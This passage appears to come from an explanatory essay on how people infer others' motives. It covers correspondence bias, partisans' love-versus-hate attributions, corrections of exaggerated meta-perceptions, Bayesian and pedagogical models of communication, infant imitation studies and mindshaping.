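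The standard in both cases is what the targets said about themselves, which may flatter them. A student might tell a researcher that money makes no difference to him but turn up only when he is paid. If nearly everyone claims to care less about money than other people do, the answers must be wrong on average, but people could be misjudging others or misdescribing themselves. A stronger test would offer real payment to some potential donors and not to others, and compare the number who give blood with the number observers predicted.

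### How well do these effects stand?

The effects are in order of how reliably researchers find them, whether or not they are mistakes.

| Effect | Evidence for the pattern | Standard for calling it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect effect | Very large, several replications, one failure | A view about how to use "intentionally" |
| Correspondence bias | Large, replicated in many samples | An assigned act is weak evidence of attitude |
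| Hostile attribution | Usually modest, found in many studies | How other people read the same event |
| Overestimated self-interest | Clear in the original studies; not among the 28 findings in *Many Labs 2* | The targets' own reports |
| Intentionality bias | Small, mixed replications | Usually none; in one design, a hidden pulley |
| General actor–observer difference | About zero on average | None |

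Correspondence bias is the best candidate for a shared mistake about motives. The side-effect effect is at least as reliable, but it mostly concerns what people call intentional, and they could all agree on that without misjudging anyone. Overestimating self-interest would be a more serious error, because it concerns what people want from their work and from one another, but the standard for judging it an error is weaker.

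### What does correction show?

If people make a mistake because they have overlooked something, drawing their attention to it should help. Jones and Harris tried this by having some participants write an essay on an assigned side before reading someone else's. Even after this experience, these participants inferred as much about the other writer's views from the essay as everyone else did.

Writing a pro-Castro essay first may have changed how people estimated another writer's attitude. Among seven people who read an assigned pro-Castro essay without first writing one, estimates of the writer's attitude closely followed their own attitudes (r = 0.93). Among eight who had written one first, there was no such relationship. These groups are tiny, but the result fits the idea that people use themselves as evidence when they are unsure. Those who wrote first seem to have stopped doing this without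 becoming any less inclined to take the essay as the writer's real view.

People do allow for circumstances when they have attention to spare. In 1988, Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull showed participants silent films of a woman who looked anxious, and told some of them that she was discussing embarrassing topics. Participants who only had to watch took the topics into account and judged her less anxious by nature. Those who also had to memorise the topics made much less allowance for them, even though they were rehearsing the information that explained her behaviour. This suggests that people often first attribute behaviour to character and adjust for the situation afterwards, if at all.

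Researchers can call an inference about motives mistaken only if they assume something about how wants lead to behaviour. Jones and Harris assumed, as almost anyone would, that an essay is good evidence of its writer's beliefs if the writer chose the position freely and poor evidence if it was assigned. If an observer thought students wrote the opposite of what they believed, the experiment could show that he read too much into assigned essays, but not that he inferred the opposite of the writer's real view from every freely chosen one.

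## Why do political opponents disagree about each other's motives?

Political opponents can watch the same vote or battle and give opposite accounts of why people took part. Each side tends to say that it acts mainly out of love for its own group and that the other side acts mainly out of hatred, a pattern psychologists call motive attribution asymmetry. If a side describes its own motives accurately, its opponents are misjudging it.

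Political opponents can disagree about each other's motives because the same behaviour can fit several. As *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out, taking part in a conflict often both helps one's own group and hurts the other, so a person might do it out of love for their own group, hatred of the other, or both.

### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, measured the pattern in two conflicts. They asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans how much either their own party or the other one was motivated by feelings such as compassion for its own members and hatred of its opponents. They also asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The Americans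 answered on a seven-point scale, and the Israelis and Palestinians on a four-point scale. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Who answered | Whose motives | Love of own group | Hatred of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
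| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

The Palestinians rated love and hatred almost equally as their own motives. Waytz and colleagues report in a supplement that, when they had to choose one, 58 per cent of Palestinians said love mattered more to Palestinians, whereas 90 per cent of Israelis said hatred did.

The researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error. We can look for errors by comparing each group's view of its opponents with the opponents' view of themselves. By that standard, Israelis were right about hatred as a Palestinian motive, rating it 3.27 while Palestinians rated it 3.29, but they underestimated love. Palestinians erred mostly by overestimating hatred as an Israeli motive, which they rated more than a point higher than Israelis did. These comparisons are rough because the two groups answered in different languages, one by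 telephone and the other face to face. The American figures can't be used this way because about four in five participants leaned Democratic, so most of the self-descriptions concern Democrats and most of the descriptions of opponents concern Republicans.

People may also flatter themselves when they describe their own motives, so some researchers have used games in which players can help their own side with or without hurting the other. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports such games with football fans and supporters of political parties. The games showed that hatred of the other group can matter, depending on how hostile the groups are and whether they disagree about morality, although earlier research had suggested that people take part in conflicts mainly out of love for their own group. Players were more likely to show hatred by denying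 their rivals a benefit than by actively harming them. Someone who attributes some hatred to political opponents may therefore be right.

The American result has been replicated. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) wrote that nobody had yet replicated it, and found a large asymmetry in two new samples of 635 and 641 Democrats and Republicans. The asymmetry was at least as large when 500 people from the second sample answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly but did not judge their own party's motives more kindly. Feeling threatened may cause people to see the other party as motivated by hatred, or may result from seeing it that way.

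There is less evidence from other conflicts. *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, a study of Denmark, notes that Muslims and non-Muslims in Europe often each see themselves as merely responding to the other's hostility, but it did not test the asymmetry.

### Paying for accuracy

In their last study, which included 331 Democrats and Republicans, Waytz and colleagues told some participants that whoever judged the other party's motives most accurately would receive $12. Participants without this offer rated the other party's hatred higher than its love (5.27 versus 3.89 out of 7), while those with the offer rated its love higher than its hatred (4.70 versus 4.35).

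The instructions explained that the researchers would compare the answers with what the other party had said about itself. A participant who thought his opponents were hateful but would never admit it could therefore improve his chances of earning the bonus by hiding his own view. The bonus may have led people to predict what their opponents would say about themselves, without changing their own opinions of those opponents.

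There is some evidence that the bonus did more than that. Participants in the bonus group were also slightly more optimistic about resolving political disputes (3.52 against 3.14 out of 7) and slightly less inclined to think their opponents could never change, even though those answers earned them no money. But the bonus did not reliably make them more willing to negotiate. In an earlier study of 498 Israelis, asking people to imagine a typical Palestinian's thoughts or grief did not change the motives they attributed to Palestinians. Imagining a partner's perspective similarly did little for couples.

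### How hostile do partisans think the other side is?

People's views of their opponents' motives may depend partly on how they think those opponents see them. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) told participants about one American party trying to change a rule in a way that could hurt the other, for example by making a governor from the other party disclose his taxes. Some participants said how much they disliked the other party's action. Others guessed how much the other party would dislike the same action by their own party, and both Democrats and Republicans guessed much too high, by about the same amount.

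The researchers found the same error in a sample of 536 people matched to the American population. Participants also overestimated how much members of their own party would dislike such actions, though by less, so part of the error may be a general belief that other people react more strongly than they actually do. When one party's action in the story would benefit the other party, participants accurately predicted the other party's reaction.

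Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues also found that members of both parties exaggerate how much the other side dislikes and dehumanises them (*Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, 2020). Those who felt more disliked and dehumanised wanted less contact with the other party and were more willing to support policies that would harm the country to benefit their own side. A 2021 replication of the work on group reactions found similar exaggeration in many countries.

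People seem to connect disliking what a party does with having a bad motive, though the two are different. In Lees and Cikara's study, participants who expected more dislike from the other party were also more likely to think it was being deliberately obstructive.

### Do corrections last?

If people misjudge their opponents because they have the wrong facts, giving them the right facts should help. Lees and Cikara told some of 1,122 participants how the other party had actually reacted. These participants rated that party about 4 points less obstructive on a 100-point scale than people who had only seen their own guesses again. The effect was larger for those whose guesses had been further off. A week later, there was no credible difference between the groups, although about a quarter of participants had dropped out and the study could have missed a small effect.

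*Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions* reports three preregistered studies with 4,154 Americans. When participants learned that the other party dehumanised them less than they had thought, they dehumanised it less in return, and the effect lasted at least a week. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes similar research with Jewish and Arab citizens. Most people in both groups opposed violence, but each group underestimated the other's opposition. Learning the truth made participants more opposed to violence themselves.

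Overall, the evidence that such corrections work is weaker. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) describes a study of many treatments, including these corrections and conversations with opponents. On average, the treatments improved people's feelings towards the other party by 5.3 per cent. Three-quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. In Brazil, *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* found that correcting beliefs about other people's opinions around the 2022 elections had tiny effects (0.04 to 0.05 in standardised terms) on some political views and no consistent effect on others.

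Mistaken beliefs about political opponents may not cause much of the hostility toward them. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) followed 9,810 people in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* and found that participants' beliefs about the other party changed a good deal from one survey to the next. The researchers also gave some participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought. Those participants revised their beliefs but did not become more hostile.

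Most of these trials measured feelings, political views or support for violence. Lees and Cikara's trial directly tested a judgement about what opponents were trying to do, and its effect was small and probably brief. The 2021 replication tested such judgements and also found that learning the truth made people judge their opponents' motives less harshly.

### Disagreeing while reasoning alike

Two people can disagree about a motive even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose Ruth and Daniel see a senator vote to cut a programme that mostly helps the other party's voters. They agree that such a vote is twice as likely if he is hostile to those voters as if he is not. Before the vote, Ruth puts the chance that he is hostile at 20 per cent and Daniel puts it at 70 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds that he is hostile.

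| | Odds before | Odds after | Chance he is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33 per cent |
| Daniel | 7 to 3 | 14 to 3 | 82 per cent |

Ruth still thinks he is probably not hostile, while Daniel is now fairly sure he is. More votes would bring their views closer if each were separate evidence of the same strength. After five such votes, Ruth would put the chance that he is hostile at 89 per cent and Daniel at 99.

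But they may never agree if they also have to judge whether their source is biased. Suppose they start again at 20 and 70 per cent, and learn about the senator only from a newspaper that both think is equally likely to be fair or slanted. A fair paper would call a hostile senator's votes spiteful nine times in ten, and any other senator's one time in ten. A slanted paper would call the votes spiteful nine times in ten whatever the senator's motive.

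Every report Ruth and Daniel read calls the senator's vote spiteful. After the first, Ruth puts the chance that he is hostile at 31 per cent and Daniel puts it at 81. Further reports barely change their estimates, because a slanted newspaper would also print a long run of such reports. However many they read, Ruth never goes above about 33 per cent and Daniel never goes above about 82. Ruth ends up thinking there is a 17 per cent chance that the newspaper is fair, and Daniel puts it at 41. They now disagree about the newspaper as well as the senator, although they started with the same view of it and read the same reports.

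Observers may also have to judge the senator's competence. If he wrongly believed that the programme did not work, he may have voted to cut it without wanting to hurt anyone. People often think their opponents are incompetent. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found that Democrats and Republicans both rated the other side as more unintelligent than immoral. In inverse planning terms, they found more fault with their opponents' planner than with their reward function. Waytz and colleagues asked participants only about love and hatred, so their results may overstate how central hatred is to how people explain their opponents.

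### Which explanation fits best?

Ruth and Daniel disagree because they start with different priors. Real opponents also see different evidence. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people tend to show affection among friends and anger towards rivals, so each side sees more of the other's anger than its affection. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people also judge ordinary members of the other party by its politicians and by unrepresentative acts, such as the storming of the US Capitol.

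Many people also lack basic facts about their opponents. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, people in one survey guessed that 38 per cent of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when the real figure was 2.2 per cent. People may also exaggerate political disagreement without having bad information or ill will. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* describes a model in which this happens solely because people perceive others' opinions differently depending on how much opinions vary within their own group.

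Another explanation is motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence in a way that supports what one would like to believe. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* found that when one member of another group behaved badly, participants attributed bad behaviour, but not good behaviour, to the group's other members. With their own group, they treated good and bad behaviour alike. This would happen if people wanted to think badly of outsiders, but also if they already had a low opinion of outsiders and dismissed good behaviour as an exception.

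Some answers may simply express loyalty. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes evidence that partisans feel more pressure from their own side to hate opponents than most of them would like. Someone under that pressure might tell a researcher that the other party is hateful without quite believing it. The effect of the $12 bonus fits this explanation, but it also fits motivated reasoning, because people may think more carefully when they are paid to be accurate. In PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Graham, the researcher behind a 2025 experiment, says that payment also reduces partisan differences on economic questions, but that it remains unclear whether people had been lying or reasoning in a biased way.

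Loyalty and motivated reasoning explain Lees and Cikara's findings less convincingly. In one condition, participants predicted how "Party B" would react to "Party A", with no real party names. They had no side to defend, yet they overestimated Party B's dislike about as much as participants did when the parties were named. If participants with real opponents had mainly wanted to make them look bad, they would probably also have underestimated how warmly the other party would respond to a helpful act.

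Different priors and different information therefore probably explain much of why people overestimate their opponents' hostility. Motivated reasoning or loyalty probably also partly causes the asymmetry between love and hatred, since a small payment reversed it.

Political opponents presumably have the same general ability to infer goals, and may easily agree about what a stranger in a maze is trying to reach. When they judge one another, the majority view can depend on how many people from each party are asked. The first survey by Waytz and colleagues had four Democrats for every Republican, and in a sample like that, most participants would probably say that hatred drives Republicans more than love does. If the proportions were reversed, most would probably say the same of Democrats.

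## How do language and teaching settle what behaviour leaves open?

Most of the people in the examples so far were not trying to communicate. A woman on her way to lunch picks a route that gets her there, regardless of who is watching. But if she wants a colleague to know what she likes, she can choose words or actions that will show him. He can then consider why she chose them over the alternatives, and so learn more than he would if she had produced the same words or actions by chance.

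### Why did she say "apples"?

Suppose the woman tells her colleague that she likes apples. He initially thinks it equally likely that she likes only apples or that she likes both apples and bananas. Her statement is true either way, but she would always say "apples" if she liked only apples, and only half the time if she liked both and named one at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she likes only apples therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

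Suppose she wants to inform him. If she likes both, saying "bananas" would make him certain that she does, because he has not considered that she might like only bananas. If she said "apples", he would give her liking both a probability of only 0.33. If she chooses each word in proportion to how well it informs him, she will say "bananas" three times in four. She is then less likely to say "apples" if she likes both, so hearing it raises the probability that she likes only apples to 0.80. She may expect him to reason like this and choose her words accordingly, and he may allow for that too.

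| Rounds of this reasoning | Chance she says "apples" if she likes both | Probability she likes only apples, once she has said it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.13 | 0.89 |

Further rounds raise the probability towards 1. But if the colleague also thinks she might like only bananas, the gain disappears. A woman who likes both fruits then has no good word for it, since "apples" and "bananas" would mislead him equally, and the probability stays at 0.67 however many rounds he works through. If she could also have said "apples and bananas", her leaving out bananas becomes informative, because she had a better way to say that she likes both. One round then raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.86.

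### Models of helpful speakers

The table follows a model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. It has one rule for the teacher and one for the learner:

P(example | idea) ∝ P(idea | example)^α

P(idea | example) ∝ P(example | idea) × P(idea)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right idea, and α sets how strongly she does so. When α is zero, she picks at random among true examples. The researchers set it to 1 throughout. The teacher's rule and the learner's rule depend on each other, so the researchers start with a teacher who picks at random and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. They do not claim that people repeat this calculation in their heads.

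The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, applies similar reasoning to conversation. It starts with a literal listener, who only rules out what would make the speaker's words false. After hearing "apples", he would give apples a probability of 0.5. The speaker chooses her words by the softmax rule, weighing how informative they would be to the literal listener against the effort of saying them. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to her choice. If both words take equal effort and α is 1, he gives apples a probability of 0.75. The model usually adds no further layers of reasoning. It explains why someone who says she ate some of the pizza seems to mean that there is some left, although her words would also be true if she had eaten it all.

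Both models are forms of inverse planning in which the speaker's goal is to change what someone else believes. Bohn and Frank write in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* that these inferences assume speakers are cooperative and rational, and that in principle they apply to gestures as well as words. The models represent this cooperation with a positive α. If the woman preferred to mislead her colleague (an α of −1) and liked both fruits, she would say "apples" three times in four, and his confidence should stop at 0.57.

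Shafto and colleagues tested their model with teaching games. In one, 18 students saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points to help someone else guess where it was. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points they put inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97 per cent of those outside were close to its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle guessed rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked their own points did not. The two groups saw different points, so their beliefs about who chose the points may not fully explain the difference.

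A second game is better evidence. In it, 84 people judged which lines belonged to a category after seeing three examples. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the examples inferred a narrower category than those who didn't, regardless of how the examples had actually been chosen. They seem to have assumed that a teacher would have included longer or shorter lines if these had belonged.

### Showing and doing

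Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, studied how people convey what is worth having or avoiding. Participants moved a circle across a grid to a yellow square worth 10 points. Squares of three other colours (orange, purple and blue) were either harmless or lost them 2 points, depending on the colour, which gave eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were harmless. Half simply played, while the other half also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then have to cross a new grid.

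People who were only playing usually took an efficient route. Those with a partner stepped on more coloured squares, and on squares of more colours. If orange and blue were both harmless, for instance, they might cross some of each when one colour would have been enough to reach the goal. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had already found in two experiments that people change their behaviour this way when teaching.

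Other participants then watched these routes and judged which colours were harmless. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times higher if the player had been showing. Telling them that the player was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. In a further experiment, with squares that could carry a player over dangerous ones, showing helped again, but telling observers that the player was trying to communicate made no difference. People clearly act differently when they want to be understood, but it is less clear that adult observers draw extra conclusions from knowing that someone wants to be understood. They may not need to, because even a simulated observer that treated every player as only seeking points learned more from the players who were showing.

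An observer can also learn from someone who is not trying to help, but may have to wait for information that a teacher could give at the start. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players in a treasure hunt could pay to watch an expert who was pursuing her own goal. On one map, they watched for an average of 2.9 steps, by which time the expert had revealed the location of a useful object by turning towards it. When the researchers added two more places where the object could be, the average rose to 7.0 steps.

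Words save even more time, but they depend on the speaker and listener seeing the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports a teaching game in which spoken instruction suffered more than demonstration when teacher and learner could perceive different things. But demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

### Do infants expect to be taught?

In 2009, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that infants come prepared to learn from teaching, a theory called natural pedagogy. In this theory, infants treat eye contact, their own name and the sing-song voice that adults use with babies as signs that someone is about to show them something worth remembering. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, put it under another. Ten-month-olds usually keep searching under the first. They did this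 less often when the adult had neither called their name nor looked back and forth between them and the container. Perhaps the infants who got these signals had taken the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs, but the signals may also have fixed their attention on the first container.

The best-known evidence comes from studies in which infants watched an adult light a lamp with the forehead. In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff reported that almost 70 per cent of 14-month-olds copied this action a week later, although using a hand would have been easier. In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király investigated why. When the adult had a blanket round her shoulders and her hands free, 69 per cent of infants copied the head touch. When she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with her hands, only 21 per cent did. The researchers concluded that infants inferred she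 had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but little choice when they were occupied. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar pattern with a toy animal whose path a barrier sometimes blocked.

The lamp result has a simpler explanation. Infants may have been looking at the odd blanket wrapped around the adult and missed what she did with her head. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 58 infants. The researchers first replicated the original result: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. For another group, the adult's hands were also occupied, but she had already worn the blanket through a five-minute warm-up, and 11 of 15 infants copied her. Infants who reason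 about alternatives should have copied her no more often than the first group that saw her with her hands occupied. The researchers also tried distracting infants from an adult with free hands by putting smiley faces on the table. In that group, 8 of 15 copied her, which was not reliably different from either of the first two groups.

Markus Paulus and colleagues raised a different objection, that infants more easily copy a posture like their own. Infants rest their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. Their account could explain the original result, but not why infants who were used to the blanket copied the adult.

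Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) found no reliable difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. But the adult never pretended to be cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were covered, and in the first study only ten children saw them uncovered. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants of the same age watched an adult with free hands hit a cup with her elbow, but the infants then hit it with their hands. In *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, Altınok, Király and Gergely report that infants copied the head touch selectively from people who spoke their own language, but that a follow-up with slightly older infants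 found this only with video demonstrations.

The head-touch study is therefore weak evidence that infants ask why a demonstrator chose one action over another. The evidence for four-year-olds is better. Ho and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which an experimenter used a magnetic block to pick up paper clips. Children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to make these blocks work if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" than if he had deliberately put the first block on the clips without addressing the children, or had seemed to drop it there. Three-year-olds showed no such difference. The four-year-olds could have been responding to the instruction to look, but they also had reason to think that the experimenter was showing them how such blocks work.

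These inferences go wrong when the teacher is not as thorough as the learner assumes. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching makes children learn the intended lesson quickly but consider fewer other possibilities. In their experiments, preschoolers who had been taught one function of a toy explored it less and discovered fewer of its other functions. Likewise, in the fruit example, if the woman names a fruit at random but the colleague credits her with three rounds of careful choice, he will put the probability of "apples only" at 0.89 when it should be 0.67.

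### Whom to believe

A listener has to judge both whether a speaker knows the answer and whether she is willing to give it. Children start judging knowledge early. In a 2004 study by Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris, three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. When the two later disagreed about an unfamiliar object, children tended to believe the one who had been right. Judging honesty seems to take longer. Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber reported in 2009 that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one, but children only began to understand at about four that a known liar's statement was false.

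Adults are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies from how people speak. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled many experiments in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Participants believed most statements, including slightly more than half of the lies. Adults can do better by considering what a speaker stands to gain. A guest who dislikes the soup still has a reason to praise it in front of the cook, but she has less reason to ask for the recipe a week later.

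People usually know what they want better than anyone else does, though they can be mistaken. Their stated reasons can also distinguish between desires that lead to the same action. Two women walk to the far café every day, one for the soup and the other to avoid her manager, who eats at the near one. If they tell a colleague these reasons, he can predict that the first will stop going when the café drops soup from its menu, and that the second will stop when the manager changes jobs. If the first woman keeps going after the soup is gone, he has some reason to doubt what she told him.

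### Combining words with actions

Some computer models now use language alongside inverse planning. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes as input short stories about a player trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In one story, the gold is behind two locked doors, the silver is behind one, and the bronze is in the open. The player picks up one key. A language model translates the story into code that describes the layout and the player's actions, and an inverse planner then infers which trophy she probably wants.

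The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of 46 people on 18 stories. The model matched people better than language models did when they answered the question directly, although the largest of those, GPT-4, did moderately well on the simpler stories. The human judgements look more uniform than they were, because the researchers excluded six people who had disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of seven stories. The language also comes from a narrator, who tells the model where the doors are and what the player did, but the player never says what she is after.

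A model that Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues published in 2024 interprets a person's requests by treating what she says and does as parts of one plan. Suppose there is a gem behind a red door to the east, another behind a blue door to the east, and a third behind a red door to the west. If she walks east, she could want either of the gems there. If she asks a helper for a red key, she could want either of the gems behind red doors. If she does both, only the gem behind the red door to the east fits.

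### What does taking people at their word assume?

The helper can draw that conclusion only if she asks for keys that she needs. Words are also behaviour, and someone who always says the opposite of what she wants could use the same words as a sincere speaker. If a colleague starts out 95 per cent sure that the woman is sincere, he should be no more than 95 per cent sure that she likes the far café, even after she has said so every day for a year.

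A listener can check what a speaker says about things other than her wants. If she tells him that a nearby café is shut and he finds it shut, he learns that she uses these words as he does and tells the truth about cafés. To trust what she says about her wants, he must also assume that she uses words the same way and is truthful there too. He could defend this assumption by arguing that someone who misreported her wants would keep being served food she hates and would soon stop, but that argument assumes that she acts to get what she wants, which her behaviour could not establish.

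The assumption of sincerity is still worth making, because a person's answer can be much stronger evidence than an action. Suppose the colleague can think of 20 equally likely explanations for the woman's walk. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will give the true one if he asks, and that otherwise she will pick one of the 20 at random. Once she answers, the probability of the explanation she gives rises from 5 per cent to 81 per cent. An action 7.4 times as likely under one explanation as under any of the others, like the step east in the corridor, would raise that explanation's probability only to 28 per cent. Even if he thought the chance of a true answer was just 30 per cent, her answer would raise the probability to about 34 per cent.

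Her words can also describe how she went wrong. If she says that she meant to have a salad but could not resist the doughnuts, she has told him both what she wanted and why she did something else. To learn this from what she eats for lunch, he would have to make separate assumptions about her knowledge, habits and self-control, and make them again for the next person. He can replace all of these with the single assumption that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so, which applies equally well to cafés, careers and medical treatment.

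People's answers are much less informative if their untrue answers are all alike. Suppose that whenever the woman does not give her true reason, she says that the food is better, because it sounds sensible. That answer raises the probability that she goes for the food from 5 per cent to only 21 per cent, even though she tells the truth 80 per cent of the time. If she says she goes for the doughnuts, however, her colleague can be sure that she does, because on these assumptions she would say so only if it were true.

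## Do people agree because they learn to act in readable ways?

A woman who explains why she walks to the far café helps her colleague understand her. People may constantly help one another in this way without speaking, by behaving as others expect. If children learn to do this as they grow up, observers may agree about other people's goals partly because those people have made themselves easy to interpret.

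Philosophers use the term mindshaping for the social processes that make people's minds and conduct more alike, and so easier to interpret. They contrast it with mindreading, which means working out what someone already thinks or wants. Matteo Mameli coined the term mindshaping in 2001, in *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution*, and Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have since developed the idea furthest.

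### Why shaping might help

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki (2026) starts from much the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann, which is that any behaviour fits endless combinations of thoughts. He argues that observers can ignore most of these combinations because they and the people around them have learnt to notice familiar facts and prefer familiar outcomes. People learn this by copying others in detail, being taught, following norms, and telling stories about themselves that they then try to live up to.

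Adults seem to consider only a few explanations for what someone does, but the inverse planning models don't explain where those few come from. If Zawidzki is right, people in a community think of the same few motives because they all grew up acting on them.

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares learning to act in readable ways to learning chess. A beginner who learns the rules and strategies also becomes able to see what other players are trying to do. If her opponent makes a senseless move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than that he is following unusual rules, and they sort out who. McGeer thinks people treat puzzling behaviour in daily life the same way, by demanding an explanation or telling the person to behave properly. Most people have a reason to go along with this because, as *Prescriptive ‘selves’ and self-illness ambiguity* points out, they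 benefit when others understand them.

Both sides of the debate generally accept that people shape one another, but they disagree about whether this shaping comes before the ability to attribute beliefs and desires accurately. In *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki (2013) argues that people can make accurate attributions only because of earlier shaping, both in human evolution and today. Mameli's paper suggests the opposite order, since it describes the effects of expectations on people as a result of our disposition to read minds.

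### Standing in a queue

Suppose a man walks into a crowded bakery and stops behind the last person facing the counter. An observer can think of six equally likely reasons. He may want to buy something, shelter from the rain, wait for a friend, look at the cakes, talk to the woman in front of him or rest his legs. If the town has no custom of queuing, a man is equally likely to stop there whichever reason he has, so the chance that he wants to buy something stays at 17 per cent.

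Suppose the town does queue. Customers stop in that spot 95 per cent of the time, and people with any one of the other five reasons stop there 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he wants to buy something rises to 66 per cent. If people who are not buying also learn to keep out of the way, and stop there only 2 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 90 per cent. A visitor who does not know the custom might still stop there for any of the six reasons, and a local observer would be much too confident that he was a customer.

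People keep the custom going by correcting one another. If the man goes straight to the counter, the others tell him where the queue ends instead of concluding that he is not a customer. McGeer and Zawidzki see corrections like this as evidence that we attribute thoughts and wants to people mainly to regulate them. In *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, Peters (2018) replies that correcting people makes just as much sense if we want our predictions about them to stay reliable.

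Following a norm may also reveal little about what someone wants. The man in the queue would look the same if he longed to push in front, or if he were buying bread he hates for a neighbour. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* makes a similar point by citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The twigs inside still grow in different directions. If mindshaping makes only behaviour alike, observers could agree about one another and predict one another well, yet be wrong about what most people want.

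### Living up to what one has said

A promise can make a person easier to predict even if she had no preference before she made it. Suppose a woman is equally likely to eat at either of two cafés tomorrow. She then tells a colleague that she will meet him at the nearer one. Because she would feel bad about letting him down, the chance that she goes there rises to 90 per cent, so he is right to expect her.

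McGeer thinks that in much of what people say about their own minds, they speak with the authority of an author: a person asked what she wants makes up her mind as she answers and then holds herself to the answer. Peters describes studies in which people mistakenly believed they had decided or wanted something, and then acted accordingly. So when people's later choices match what they said, a researcher can't easily tell whether they knew what they wanted or kept their word.

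People can also come to have the goals that others attribute to them. In one of Peters's examples, a cabinetmaker wrongly believes that his son wants to follow him into the trade. He gives the boy tools and praises his work, the boy practises because he enjoys the attention, and eventually he wants to become a cabinetmaker. Researchers measuring accuracy would score the father as wrong at first and right a few years later, although he never became a better judge of his son.

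The same could happen between political opponents. Peters (2025), in *Politicizing mindshaping*, argues that political labelling can be a form of mindshaping and is probably common. If people become more hostile after being called hateful, their opponents' exaggerated view of them will become more accurate.

### Making one movement easy to read

People can also make a single action clearer without changing what they usually want or do. Suppose two cups stand side by side. The easiest ways of reaching for them begin almost identically, so an observer can't tell at first which cup a person wants. The person reaching can make it obvious that she wants the left-hand cup by first swinging her hand out to the left.

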